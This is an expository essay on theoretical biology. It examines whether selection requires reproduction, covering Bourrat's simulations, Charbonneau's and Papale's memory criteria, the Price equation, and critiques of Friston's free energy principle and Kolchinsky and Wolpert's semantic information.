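If "undergo selection" means only that better configurations survive or multiply more than worse ones, the law makes a real prediction that is sometimes false. Suppose one RNA sequence of length ten copies itself twice as fast as all the others, and the copying process gets each unit wrong one time in ten. Only about 35 per cent of its copies are perfect. Twice 0.35 is 0.70, so the sequence's numbers fall by about 30 per cent relative to the rest in each round. It nearly disappears, and the functional information of the typical sequence falls,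 even though selection favours the best sequence throughout.

Population geneticists have long known that selection fails when mutation is too frequent or the population is too small. With these conditions added, the law would be testable and true in many cases, but for things that reproduce it would add little to existing theory. Lynch's complaint about the neglect of mutation and chance is strongest here.

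The corresponding prediction for things that don't reproduce is modest. Suppose molecules form at random, and one kind in 100 lasts 100 days on average while the rest last a day. The durable kinds will grow from 1 per cent of the mixture to about half. That durability amounts to 6.6 bits of functional information, and the mixture will stay at that level as long as the supply and conditions stay the same. Chemists could test this, but they would be testing sorting by durability, and they could state the result without mentioning information.

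Wong and colleagues suggest a test on Titan, a moon of Saturn. Sunlight there breaks up methane in the atmosphere, producing hydrogen and compounds such as acetylene. Without a fresh supply of methane, the atmosphere would last in its present state for only about 30 million years. Acetylene that reaches the surface might form graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that holds hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could react to make new methane, which would help the cycle continue. Wong and colleagues propose that selection for storing hydrogen could favour graphene over other products, and that NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it.

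Graphene might form on Titan simply because acetylene reacts that way on a suitable surface, so showing selection would require evidence that graphene became more common because it stores hydrogen. If Dragonfly found no graphene, that would count against the speculation about Titan but not against the law, because the law's defenders could reply that selection for storing hydrogen never began.

### A description instead of a process

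Some biologists have kept the idea of selection for function but dropped the claim that it is a new law. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, treat it as a way of describing systems in which parents and offspring are hard to identify, such as tumours, bacterial films and the chemistry that preceded life. They deny that it is a new causal process. Earlier medical papers made stronger claims. *A new perspective on tumor progression* (2024) presented it as an additional evolutionary dynamic at the level of the whole tumour, and *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) treated Darwinian selection as a special case of it.

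Thomas and colleagues also limit it to cases where several configurations exist side by side, so that some can outlast others. This excludes unique systems such as the biosphere, although a table in the same paper lists Gaia among the examples. They leave open whether one could compare successive states of a single planet instead. They also accept that differences in persistence cannot produce cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variants.

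Thomas and colleagues' experimental support for the stage before life doesn't quite meet these conditions. When a chemical mixture was repeatedly wetted and dried, some patterns of composition carried over from one cycle to the next without replication. But this happened inside a single mixture, and they acknowledge that it shows retention before there is any population to select from.

Thomas and colleagues use dormant seeds as an example. Suppose good and bad years alternate. A seed that germinates in a good year leaves four seeds, one that germinates in a bad year leaves none, and dormant seeds always survive. A plant whose seeds all germinate at once has no descendants after the first bad year. If half of the seeds stay dormant, the number of seeds grows 2.5-fold in a good year and halves in a bad one, so it increases by 25 per cent every two years. Thomas and colleagues agree that ordinary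 natural selection explains dormancy completely, as long as success is measured over many years. Describing dormancy as selection for function only emphasizes that the mixture of seeds helps the population last.

### What "function" adds to persistence

Thomas and colleagues define a function as a contribution to a system's maintenance or performance, whether or not past selection favoured it. Philosophers have stricter definitions, and under the test Hermida and Okasha apply to Gaia, a side effect is not a function merely because it helps.

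For things with static persistence, "function" means only durability. Wong and colleagues, for example, suggest measuring the function of a pattern of sand dunes by the smallest disturbance that would destroy it.

The word "function" is more useful for systems with parts that do different jobs. A chemist can measure how much an enzyme speeds up a reaction without knowing whether the cell will survive, and the faster reaction may not help the cell last. Szostak could likewise measure how strongly an RNA molecule bound to its target independently of how many copies it left. In such cases, "selection for function" describes a cause that one can check. But the known examples are enzymes and RNA molecules that owe their abilities to rounds of copying, and no one has yet found a comparable division of labour that arose among things that persist without being copied.

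## Whether natural selection requires reproduction

The philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau thinks natural selection can build complex adaptations in a population whose members have no parents. According to Zhang and Li, he also thinks a population without new generations, such as the grains of sand on a beach, cannot evolve at all. Most philosophers who disagree with him hold the opposite view on both points.

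Many critics grant that minimal natural selection, which works through differences in persistence alone, needs no reproduction. The serious dispute is over whether paradigmatic selection, the kind that builds complex adaptations, could occur without reproduction.

The claim about minimal selection is largely about terminology. Godfrey-Smith accepted in 2009 that one can extend Darwin's theory to things that do not reproduce, but he found the extension artificial. Bourrat replies that it seems artificial only because biologists developed the theory for organisms, and that a general account of selection should cover the simplest cases. He considers the name unimportant and wants to know whether minimal and paradigmatic selection are different processes or whether one can develop from the other.

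### Persistence as fitness

Biologists often calculate fitness by multiplying an organism's chance of surviving by the number of its offspring. Bourrat points out that this does not work for things that persist without reproducing. Both quartz and feldspar, for example, would have a fitness of zero because they have no offspring.

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposes measuring fitness by how well a lineage persists compared with others. A lineage can consist of many generations or of one organism that never reproduces, as Papale explains in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (2020). On this view, reproduction is only one of several ways a lineage can persist. Bouchard developed the idea for clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems, and Dussault and Bouchard mention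 symbioses as another application.

Comparing lineages by persistence can give a different result from comparing them by reproductive success. Suppose the members of one lineage reproduce at a rate of 2 and die at a rate of 1, and those of another reproduce at 0.2 and die at 0.1. If each lineage starts with one member and has unlimited room, each has an even chance of never dying out. But after ten units of time, the fast lineage has on average about 22,000 members and the slow one about three. If they share a limited space, the fast lineage may crowd out the slow one, and their persistence will then differ too. A comparison by persistence therefore depends on how long one waits and what else is present.

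Papale raises the familiar objection that a population without births will probably die out before its members accumulate many improvements. He thinks Bouchard's example of the aspen grove avoids this problem only because old trunks produce new ones. Godfrey-Smith had made a similar point about strawberry plants, which send out runners that grow into new plants. If the new plants vary and pass on their differences, the process is close enough to reproduction for natural selection to work.

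Arthur treats Lewontin's conditions as a special case of his own, in which the thing that persists is a population's mix of types. Suppose small beaks give finches a slight advantage $a$. The share $x$ of birds with small beaks then rises by about $ax(1-x)$ per generation. If $a=0.1$, it rises by 2.5 percentage points when half the birds have small beaks, but by only 0.9 when 90 per cent do. Arthur concludes that the population with 90 per cent small beaks is in a more persistent state.

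By the same formula, a population with 10 per cent small beaks also changes by only 0.9 points, so its state is just as persistent. Selection moves the population from 10 per cent towards 90 per cent, but the persistence of the two states doesn't indicate this direction. Arthur's conditions may still identify many systems that can adapt, but the persistence of a mix is not a substitute for the fitness of its members.

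### Bourrat's simulations

Bourrat tried to show how paradigmatic selection could develop from minimal selection. His simulations start with about 5,000 survivors. The program gives each one a fixed chance, picked at random between 0 and 0.99, of lasting through a round.

A population that contains only survivors dies out. If individuals' chances of lasting through a round come in steps of 0.01, about 430 survivors should be left after ten rounds, 29 after a hundred and one after 400. The average chance rises from about 0.5 to 0.91 in the first ten rounds. Sorting works quickly, but leaves very few individuals in which anything new could happen.

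Bourrat next replaces one survivor with a "procreator", which can make up to ten new individuals per round. They inherit nothing from it, not even the ability to procreate, and their chances of survival are random. Ten new individuals per round, lasting about five rounds on average, can keep about 50 in existence. But the procreator has a 1% chance of perishing each round. In the run that Bourrat shows, it perished before round 300, and the population died out around round 700.

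In the third simulation, at most a fifth of the new individual's offspring inherit its ability to reproduce, but this is enough to save the population. A typical individual that can reproduce has five offspring per round, a tenth of which can also reproduce, and it lives through about four rounds of reproduction. It therefore leaves about two offspring that can reproduce, more than the one needed to replace it. The population shrinks at first, then recovers to its original size by about round 100.

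Still, the most durable type levels off at about 5 per cent of this population, because offspring start with random chances of survival, however durable their parents are. When Bourrat makes offspring inherit their parent's chance of survival exactly, the most durable type soon takes over. Reproduction maintains the population's size, but improvements spread only if offspring inherit the traits that helped their parents.

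Two further simulations let inheritance evolve. In one, mutations change the share of offspring that inherit the ability to reproduce, and how reliably they inherit their parent's level of that ability. Half of the mutations make inheritance worse. But an individual that passes the ability to more of its offspring has more grandchildren, so after about 100,000 rounds more than 99.5 per cent of the population can reproduce.

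In the other model, every individual can reproduce, but at first offspring don't inherit their parent's chance of survival. Mutations change both that chance and how faithfully parents pass it on. For 130,000 rounds, the average chance of survival rises slowly from 0.5 to 0.575. Once inheritance becomes almost perfect, the average quickly rises to the maximum. Bourrat concludes that accurate replicators can be a product of natural selection and need not exist before it starts.

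That conclusion is reasonable, but Bourrat builds several important assumptions into his model. At the start, he adds the first individual that can reproduce to the population and gives it the highest survival rate and fertility that the program allows. Making new individuals requires no resources. Mutations can directly adjust the accuracy of inheritance in steps of 0.01.

Parents in the last simulation also pass on the setting of that dial, so one kind of inheritance already exists while another evolves. A chemical system that copied itself badly would probably also be bad at passing on improvements in its copying. Vasas and her colleagues studied clusters of molecules that had this sort of problem, because they passed on their composition inaccurately.

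The simulations also don't show that persistence produces the first reproducer. The 5,000 survivors live through about 26,000 rounds in total before dying out. If a survivor has a one-in-a-billion chance per round of turning into a reproducer, the chance that any of them becomes one is about one in 40,000. If each had the average chance of survival, they would live through about 9,900 rounds in total, so differences in durability improve the odds less than threefold. Bourrat shows how poor inheritance could become good inheritance, but the step from no reproduction to some reproduction still depends on chance.

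### Memory and regeneration

Bourrat accepts that paradigmatic selection needs some form of reproduction, but Charbonneau does not. In *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), he argues that selection needs only two of the effects reproduction has on a population as a whole. Multiplication supplies new members, and inheritance preserves the changes selection has made to the mix of types. He calls this preservation "memory", and thinks other processes could produce both effects without parents.

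Papale turned this idea into a replacement for Lewontin's conditions. For minimal selection, a population must have memory and variation that leads to differences in fitness. He defines memory as a correlation between the mix of types at one time and the mix at the next. Paradigmatic selection also requires regeneration, meaning that the population can maintain or increase its size by any process that multiplies its members.

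Charbonneau illustrates the idea with a researcher who builds bacteria that cannot divide and exposes them to a poison. The researcher counts the survivors of each type, enters the numbers in a spreadsheet and builds a new population in the same proportions as the survivors. Suppose half the bacteria are resistant at the start, and the survival rates are 0.9 for resistant bacteria and 0.6 for the others. The resistant share rises to 60 per cent after one round, 69 after two and 77 after three, and it passes 99 per cent in the twelfth. The shares would be the same if the surviving bacteria had divided instead.

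Zhang and Li object that the later bacteria did not evolve from the earlier ones, and that the population would disappear without the researcher. They compare the population to a swimmer whose every movement is made by other people underwater. The comparison fits the bacteria, but it leaves open whether the bacteria and the researcher together form a system that can adapt.

As described, the larger system in Charbonneau's example can only select among the types it started with. Improvements could accumulate if the researcher sometimes made mistakes while building bacteria and recorded any successful new types. But the researcher would then be copying bacteria. Although a new bacterium would have no identifiable parent, its structure would come from an earlier type, so that structure would be a replicator by Dawkins's definition.

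### Prions, holobionts and fish

Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins with the same sequence of amino acids take on their shape. Charbonneau argues that prions multiply without parents, because ribosomes make the protein and existing prions contribute no material to it. Different prion strains still compete.

Zhang and Li reply that making the protein and making a prion are different. A normal protein becomes a prion when an existing prion gives it its shape, so the existing prion is its parent. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, in which a parent passes on its form but no material. Charbonneau can hardly insist that a parent must contribute material, since he accepts that ribosomes help to multiply proteins without becoming part of them.

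Charbonneau also imagines prions that work indirectly, by disabling chaperones, which are proteins that help other proteins fold correctly. Zhang and Li answer that this would cause more misfolding in general, but most misfolded proteins are not prions. The problem is worse if there are two strains. Suppose strain A makes up 90 per cent of the prions. With the chaperones disabled, more new proteins would misfold, but nothing would make them fold like strain A instead of strain B, so A's larger share would not carry over to the next generation.

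Papale offers holobionts as a better example. A holobiont is an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in or on it. Many young hosts get their microbes from their surroundings rather than from their parents. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, each generation releases its hosts and microbes into two separate pools. Microbes then settle at random on young hosts and multiply, and hosts with more helpful microbes leave more offspring.

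Suppose hosts get an average of one helpful microbe each from the pool. About 37 per cent of hosts then get none, and 8 per cent get three or more. If successful holobionts release enough microbes to double the average, about 14 per cent of hosts in the next generation get none, and 32 per cent get three or more. The holobionts have improved, although none of them passed its own set of microbes to its offspring.

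Zhang and Li agree that this population regenerates without parent holobionts, but they deny that such holobionts can build complex adaptations of their own. The fates of host and microbes are too loosely connected, since a mutation that kills the host leaves its microbes free to live elsewhere. Useful combinations of host and microbe mutations also break up. If 1 per cent of hosts and 1 per cent of microbes carry mutations that work only together, and each host gets one microbe, about one holobiont in 10,000 has both. Its offspring are no more likely than other hosts with the mutation to get the right microbe.

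Breaking up combinations of hosts and microbes does not by itself rule out adaptation, because sexual reproduction also separates genes that work well together, and complex adaptations evolve anyway. A gene can spread if it does well on average across the combinations it occurs in, and the same might be true of a microbe. But hosts and microbes each have parents of their own, so the example shows only that a composite without parents can improve if its parts have parents.

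Charbonneau uses fish as a natural example of memory without parents. In many species, males and females release different steroids into the water, and the overall level affects the sex ratio of the next generation. The water carries information about the whole population, even though no individual fish passes on its sex. Biologists call such effects ecological inheritance because they work through the environment.

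Zhang and Li point out that the correlation is negative, so the next generation tends to reverse a change in the sex ratio instead of preserving it. The fish also inherit the capacity to respond to steroids from their parents. Charbonneau answers that a positive correlation is easy to imagine, and Zhang and Li reply that imagining a case does not make it biologically plausible.

Even if the correlation were positive, the water could store little information. If the fish could distinguish 100 levels of steroid, it would hold less than seven bits, about as much as three or four nucleotides of RNA. Papale's definition of memory concerns only how closely successive states of a population agree, but building an eye also requires the capacity to store a vast number of different states.

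### Too liberal and too strict

Zhang and Li conclude that the new criteria are too liberal, because the bacteria built from a spreadsheet meet every condition, and also too strict. To show the second problem, they describe a population that is half black and half white. Every individual is equally likely to survive, but each black one has three black offspring and each white one has one white offspring. The black share rises from 50 to 75 per cent in a generation, which is an ordinary case of natural selection. But if memory means that successive generations have similar mixes, this population has little memory, and a population in which nothing changed would have more.

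This is a problem with the wording of the criteria, and it is easily fixed by comparing the new generation with the mix that selection should have produced, 75 per cent black, instead of with the old mix. The two then match exactly. If the offspring had taken their colours at random, about half of the new generation would be black, and the comparison would show that memory had failed.

The objection that Charbonneau's criteria are too liberal is harder to answer, and an ordinary beach is enough to raise it. On a beach below a granite cliff, the grains differ in durability, the mix hardly changes from year to year, and new grains from the cliff replace those that disappear. Charbonneau allows the producer to be a different kind of thing from its product, as a ribosome is from a protein, so the cliff could count as multiplying the grains. Read literally, the criteria therefore imply that the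 beach can undergo paradigmatic selection.

It cannot, because new grains resemble the cliff rather than the grains that lasted. The criteria must also require that members that do well affect what new members are like. Parents, prions and pools of microbes meet this condition, as does a researcher who uses a spreadsheet to base new members on those that did well.

Papale thinks the burden of proof now falls on anyone who claims in advance that populations without reproduction cannot evolve by natural selection. Zhang and Li answer that changing an established theory requires at least one convincing example from nature. Neither Charbonneau nor Papale has given a natural example of paradigmatic selection in which both the members of the population and their parts lack parents.

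### What the Price equation can settle

George Price's equation separates selection among planets or survivors from changes within them. It applies to much more than survivors and organisms that reproduce, so it is a weaker test of whether natural selection requires reproduction than its apparent neutrality may suggest.

Take two collections, and match each member $i$ of the first with $w_i$ members of the second. Let $z_i$ be the member's value for some trait, and $z_i+\Delta z_i$ the average value of the members matched with it. The average in the second collection is then

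$$\bar z' = \frac{\sum_i w_i(z_i+\Delta z_i)}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\mathrm{E}(wz)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Since $\mathrm{E}(wz)=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\bar w\bar z$, subtracting the old average $\bar z$ from the new one leaves Price's two terms, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar w$ and $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar w$. The first measures selection, and the second measures changes within members.

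The derivation uses only algebra, so the equation holds for any two collections that can be matched in this way. For the black and white population, let $z$ be 1 for black and 0 for white. The covariance is 0.5 and the mean of $w$ is 2, so the first term is 0.25, which is the whole rise from 50 to 75 per cent. In the culled population from Godfrey-Smith's example, the covariance is 0.075 and the mean of $w$ is 0.75, which gives the rise from 50 to 60 per cent. In the equation, a survivor counts as its own only offspring.

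This supports the claim about minimal selection, because survival and reproduction enter the calculation in the same way. Bourrat (2015), in *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, goes further by generalising the concepts of fitness and heritability in such equations. But he also distinguishes natural selection from its possible products, such as complex adaptations, and the equation cannot show that a process will produce them.

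The equation doesn't even require a process. Suppose one street has one black door and one white door, and another has three black doors and one white. If we match the black door on the first street with the three on the second, and the white door with the white one, the first term is again 0.25, although neither street descended from the other. Anyone who uses the equation must already have decided which members of the second collection came from which members of the first, and that is what the dispute about holobionts is about.

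Because the equation divides by the mean of $w$, it also leaves out whether a population is growing or shrinking, which is the difference in numbers that matters most for building adaptations. If each A left three offspring and each B left two, instead of surviving at rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the share of A would change by the same amount, but the population would grow instead of shrinking.

### Four cases compared

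The table applies the main criteria to four cases. "Parents and offspring" refers to Lewontin's heredity condition, "memory and regeneration" to Papale's criteria for paradigmatic selection, and "cumulative selection" to Arthur's conditions.

| Case | Minimal selection | Parents and offspring | Memory and regeneration | Cumulative selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and other grains on a beach | Yes | No | Only if new grains from a cliff count | No |
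| Trunks in an aspen grove | Yes | Yes, if sprouting is reproduction | Yes | Yes |
| Strains of prion | Yes | Yes, if passing on a shape is reproduction | Yes | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Dividing bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arthur excludes the beach because it is only a sieve. He points out that even a stack of sieves with finer and finer meshes gives the same result as the finest one alone.

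The more strictly reproduction is defined, the more of the other cases count as selection without it. The aspen grove adapts without reproducing if reproduction must produce a new, genetically distinct individual, but all three cases involve reproduction if the term covers any process in which earlier members shape later ones of the same kind. The strict definition also implies that most bacteria do not reproduce, since they divide into genetically near-identical cells, so it is a poor basis for claiming that natural selection does not require reproduction.

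Papale regards memory and regeneration as matters of degree, which a table of yes-or-no answers can't show. Prions and bacteria get similar answers, but their prospects for evolving are very different, because a protein can misfold into only a limited number of stable shapes, while a bacterium can copy a gene whatever its sequence.

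## Whether a lasting system must model its surroundings

The neuroscientist Karl Friston thinks anything that lasts will look as if it is drawing conclusions about its surroundings. If he is right, persistence leads to something resembling a mind, even without reproduction.

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) reverses an older argument that living things must minimise a quantity called free energy because otherwise they would fall apart. He grants that the older argument was somewhat tautological. He now argues that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, a claim known as the free energy principle, and that this makes behaviour that looks like inference almost inevitable.

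### From a boundary to beliefs

The argument has four steps:

1. A lasting system has a boundary, and it keeps returning to a characteristic range of states.
2. The boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that someone who knows its state learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside.
3. The inside still correlates with the outside, because both interact with the boundary.
4. One can describe the changes inside as inference about the outside.

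If the state of a cell's membrane has a correlation of 0.8 with conditions outside and 0.8 with the state of the interior, and nothing else links inside and outside, then inside and outside have a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). That correlation vanishes when only moments with the same membrane state are compared. A boundary with this property is called a Markov blanket. Friston thinks such blankets are almost unavoidable where forces have a short range, because distant things then affect each other only through what lies between them. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

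The characteristic range matters because it gives each state a probability, the share of time the system spends in it. A healthy person's temperature is almost always near 37 °C, so 30 °C is improbable. The surprise of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability. Variational free energy adds a second term to the surprise:

$$F = -\ln p(b) + D\big[\,q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\,\big].$$

Here $b$ is the state of the blanket and $\eta$ is the state of the outside. The distribution $q$ is a guess about the outside that a scientist reads from the state of the inside. $D$ measures how far this guess is from the correct probabilities of $\eta$ given $b$. It is zero for a perfect guess and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never less than the surprise.

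Suppose sugar is near a cell half the time. A receptor is active 80 per cent of the time when sugar is near and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. The receptor is therefore active half the time, so its being active has a surprise of 0.69. When it is active, the chance that sugar is near is 80 per cent. $F$ is then 0.69 if the inside of the cell corresponds to a guess of 80 per cent, and 0.92 if it corresponds to a guess of 50 per cent. The cell can lower $F$ by improving the guess, or by acting so that its boundary is in a more usual state.

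Although $F$ is called a free energy, it has nothing directly to do with heat or work. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) states that it is not a physical free energy.

Friston illustrated the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles, each with a fluctuating electrochemical state. He treated the eight most interconnected particles as the inside. Their states predicted the movements of some particles beyond the blanket. Five of the 82 outside particles were more predictable than any in a control analysis that reversed the outside particles' movements in time. When he stopped inside or blanket particles from affecting their neighbours' electrochemical states, the cluster broke up.

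This is weak evidence for inference. Friston himself asks whether the inside predicted the outside movements or caused them. The break-up also has a simpler explanation. In the simulation, particles attract each other only if their electrochemical states match, so cutting the link that keeps the states matched removes the force that holds the cluster together.

### Whether the boundary is a Markov blanket

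*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that Friston and his colleagues have defined the Markov blanket in two ways, and proves that neither definition implies the other. One requires that the inside and outside of the system never influence each other directly, and the other that they be statistically independent given the state of the blanket.

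One of their counterexamples has one quantity outside, one inside and two at the boundary. The inside and the outside have no direct link, but one can calculate from the figures given that a correlation of 0.15 remains between them even when both boundary quantities are known. This is because the inside and the outside both reflect what the boundary did earlier, which its present state doesn't fully record.

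Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that the literature confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. As Pearson (2026) summarises the distinction in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, one kind is a pattern of independence in a set of probabilities, and the other also restricts how influence flows. The first kind can exist without any boundary. For example, in a simple forecasting model, once today's weather is known, yesterday's adds nothing to the forecast for tomorrow, but today is not a boundary between a system and its surroundings.

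A small leftover correlation can still be a large share of the whole correlation between inside and outside. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) calculated the leftover correlation for linear systems with weak links. If every permitted link has a strength of 0.1, compared with the rate at which each quantity returns to its average by itself, the leftover correlation is about 0.005 by their formulas, and the whole correlation is about 0.015. Knowing the boundary therefore leaves about a third of the correlation in place.

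Exact blankets occur in special arrangements, such as weakly linked systems in which influence passes one way around a loop. But Friston's derivation also requires that certain circulating flows between the inside, the boundary and the outside be absent. In these linear systems, they are absent only if the parts influence each other symmetrically. Aguilera and colleagues consider such symmetry very unusual for living things, whose exchanges with their surroundings are asymmetric.

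Defenders of the principle reply that blankets are common in large systems. *On Bayesian mechanics* reports that, for a very broad class of systems, the probability that a system has an approximate blanket approaches one as the number of dimensions grows. It concludes that essentially all physical systems have blankets. This answers the objection that blankets are rare, but if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does not distinguish a cell from a patch of seawater.

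In 2013 Friston argued that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many such difficulties to an earlier focus on fixed blankets, and allows for boundaries that move, as those of flames and organisms do. Allowing for moving boundaries is an improvement, since organisms also keep replacing their material, but it puts flames in the same category as animals.

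### A test on chemical spots

Pearson tested the statistical kind of blanket in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which form spots that grow, divide, compete for supplies and die. He compared the concentration in the core of each spot with that in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations. The table shows how strongly the two depended on each other, in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A perfect blanket would reduce the figure to zero.

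| What the comparison holds fixed | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 nats |
| Flow of chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 nats |

Holding the flow fixed strengthens the dependence between the two sides because the flow reflects their difference. If the inside is 5 and exceeds the outside by 3, the outside must be 2, even if the two sides are otherwise unrelated.

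When Pearson held fixed a thicker blanket, a band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius, the spot became almost independent of whatever lay beyond the band. The same was true of equally large disks of empty background, which needed an even thinner band. This kind of blanket results from diffusion and would surround any patch of the mixture.

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as it might in something lifelike. But a simple measure of how far a spot's shape departed from the average followed almost the same curve, and nothing in the chemical equations performs an inference. Pearson points out that a model's fit is evidence of inference only if the model could have failed to fit.

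His test covers one chemical model in one range of conditions. It also reduces each region to an average and leaves out the random fluctuations that Friston's theory assumes. Other quantities might therefore still form a Markov blanket, but the test shows that a thing can keep a boundary, grow and divide even when the obvious boundary quantities don't form a blanket.

### Whether the inside infers anything

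For a system with a perfect blanket, Friston argued in 2013 that $D$, the error in the guess, has no slope as the internal and active states change, and concluded that the error must be zero. Biehl and colleagues reply that having no slope anywhere means only that the error doesn't change with those states, so it could still be any size.

They also found systems that meet the assumptions but have no suitable guess if the guess may depend only on the inside. If it may also depend on the boundary, the claim is trivially true, because one can choose the correct probabilities as the guess.

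Later versions of the theory derive the guess from the most likely internal state given the boundary's state, instead of from the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their disproof doesn't apply to this version. But the most likely internal state depends only on the boundary, so it is unclear why the guess should be attributed to the interior. In the earlier example, the outside had a correlation of 0.8 with the membrane and only 0.64 with the interior, so the membrane was the better predictor of the outside.

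Aguilera and colleagues raise a different problem. The mathematics concerns the average direction of change over all the times the boundary is in a given state, which may differ greatly from what the system does on any one of them. A room passes through 18 °C every morning as it warms and every evening as it cools. Its average rate of change at 18 °C could be zero, even though its temperature is always changing when it reaches that point. In the simplest case that meets Friston's conditions, Aguilera and colleagues find that the average rate of change is zero to a first approximation, while the most likely state of the outside, given the boundary, keeps changing.

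Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in the equations, but say that Aguilera's group misinterpreted surprise and free energy. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, a reply to Biehl and colleagues, states the principle more cautiously. In this version, any "thing" that settles into a steady state away from equilibrium "can be construed as" performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference, and a thing by definition has a Markov blanket.

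The cautious version is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that lasting things contain models they use. The temperature inside a stone follows the temperature of the air, so it may be accurate to say that the stone carries an estimate of the air's temperature, but the stone does nothing with that estimate. Friston compares the link between inside and outside to the way pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam synchronize. The position of each pendulum then predicts the position of the other, but either clock would keep swinging without the other.

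A system uses a model if some internal state stands for something outside the system and guides its behavior, so that the system would do worse if that state were wrong. Testing this requires interfering with the system as well as describing it.

### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call any statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings syntactic information. Semantic information is the part that the system needs in order to persist. To measure it, one scrambles the correlation, in reality or in a model, and sees how much this reduces the system's ability to persist.

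A lasting system need not use information about its surroundings, let alone contain a model of them. If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would crumble over the next year at about the same rate as before. A hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean would be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that relies on remembering where it hid its food would be more likely to starve if someone moved it to an unfamiliar forest.

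A bacterium that senses sugar keeps taking new measurements, so scrambling its state once would do little harm. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble the ongoing flow of information from the surroundings to the system. Suppose sugar is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right, and the cell swims to the correct side 90 per cent of the time. It has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if it reaches the sugar and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. Scrambling the flow of information makes the cell choose a side at random.

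| System | Survival normally | Survival after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cell that swims towards sugar | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Mutant cell that swims away from sugar | 27.5% | 57.5% |

The mutant has as much information about the sugar as the normal cell, but the information harms it, so scrambling helps.

Scrambling only part of the information shows which part matters. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. A simulated agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is and can eat food up to one place away. Knowing the exact location takes 2.32 bits of information. But the agent can reach the three middle places without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes 1.37 bits, and scrambling the rest doesn't affect the agent's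 survival.

Whoever applies the test has to decide what counts as the system, how long to wait and how to measure survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly measure survival by low entropy, because an organism's parts can be arranged in far more ways when it is dead than when it is alive. They admit that low entropy doesn't identify a particular system, since a human and a rhinoceros both have it. They argue that survival is still a less arbitrary standard than a goal a scientist assigns, because almost any goal requires the system to keep existing.

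Sorting by durability can also make the measure for stored information misleading. Suppose limestone and quartz pebbles once lay in both acid streams and dry fields, and the acid has dissolved all the limestone in the streams. Equal numbers of limestone pebbles in the fields and quartz pebbles in the streams would all last if left in place. If someone scrambled their locations, half the limestone would end up in acid, and a quarter of the pebbles would dissolve. By the measure for stored information, the pebbles therefore have semantic information about their surroundings, although they sense nothing. The measure for continuing information correctly gives zero, because the pebbles acquire nothing new.

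The test therefore detects useful correlations, which may fall well short of a model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider it an advantage that they don't have to decide what internal models a system has. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. By that standard a thermostat is hardly an agent, because scrambling its readings would upset the room's temperature but not shorten the thermostat's life.

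### What useless information costs

If useful information helps a system last, useless information may be a burden. In 2012 Susanne Still and colleagues derived a lower limit on what it costs a system that responds to a changing signal. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, gives it as

$$I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}} \leq \frac{\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle}{k_BT}.$$

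$I_{\text{mem}}$ is the information, in nats, that the system's current state contains about the current signal. $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the information that the same state contains about the signal one step later, and $\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle$ is the average work the system dissipates. If a system's state contains three bits about the current signal but only one bit about the next, the system dissipates on average at least 1.4 thermal units of work per step.

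Ueltzhöffer concludes that a sufficiently efficient system must predict its surroundings. But a system that stores nothing also avoids this dissipation, since both kinds of information are then zero. The limit favours prediction only in systems that have to keep track of their surroundings anyway, for example to obtain energy.

The waste from taking up useless information is also small. The bacterium in England's calculation produces about $3.3\times10^{11}$ units of entropy in the 20 minutes it takes to divide. Even if it took up a million useless bits every second, the minimum entropy produced as a result would be about a quarter of one per cent of that. The benefit of useful information can be far larger. In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, one bit specifies which of two places contains a hamburger with a million joules of energy. Acquiring the bit takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$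 joules, and a system without it misses out on half a million joules on average. Finding food therefore seems a much stronger reason to predict than avoiding waste.

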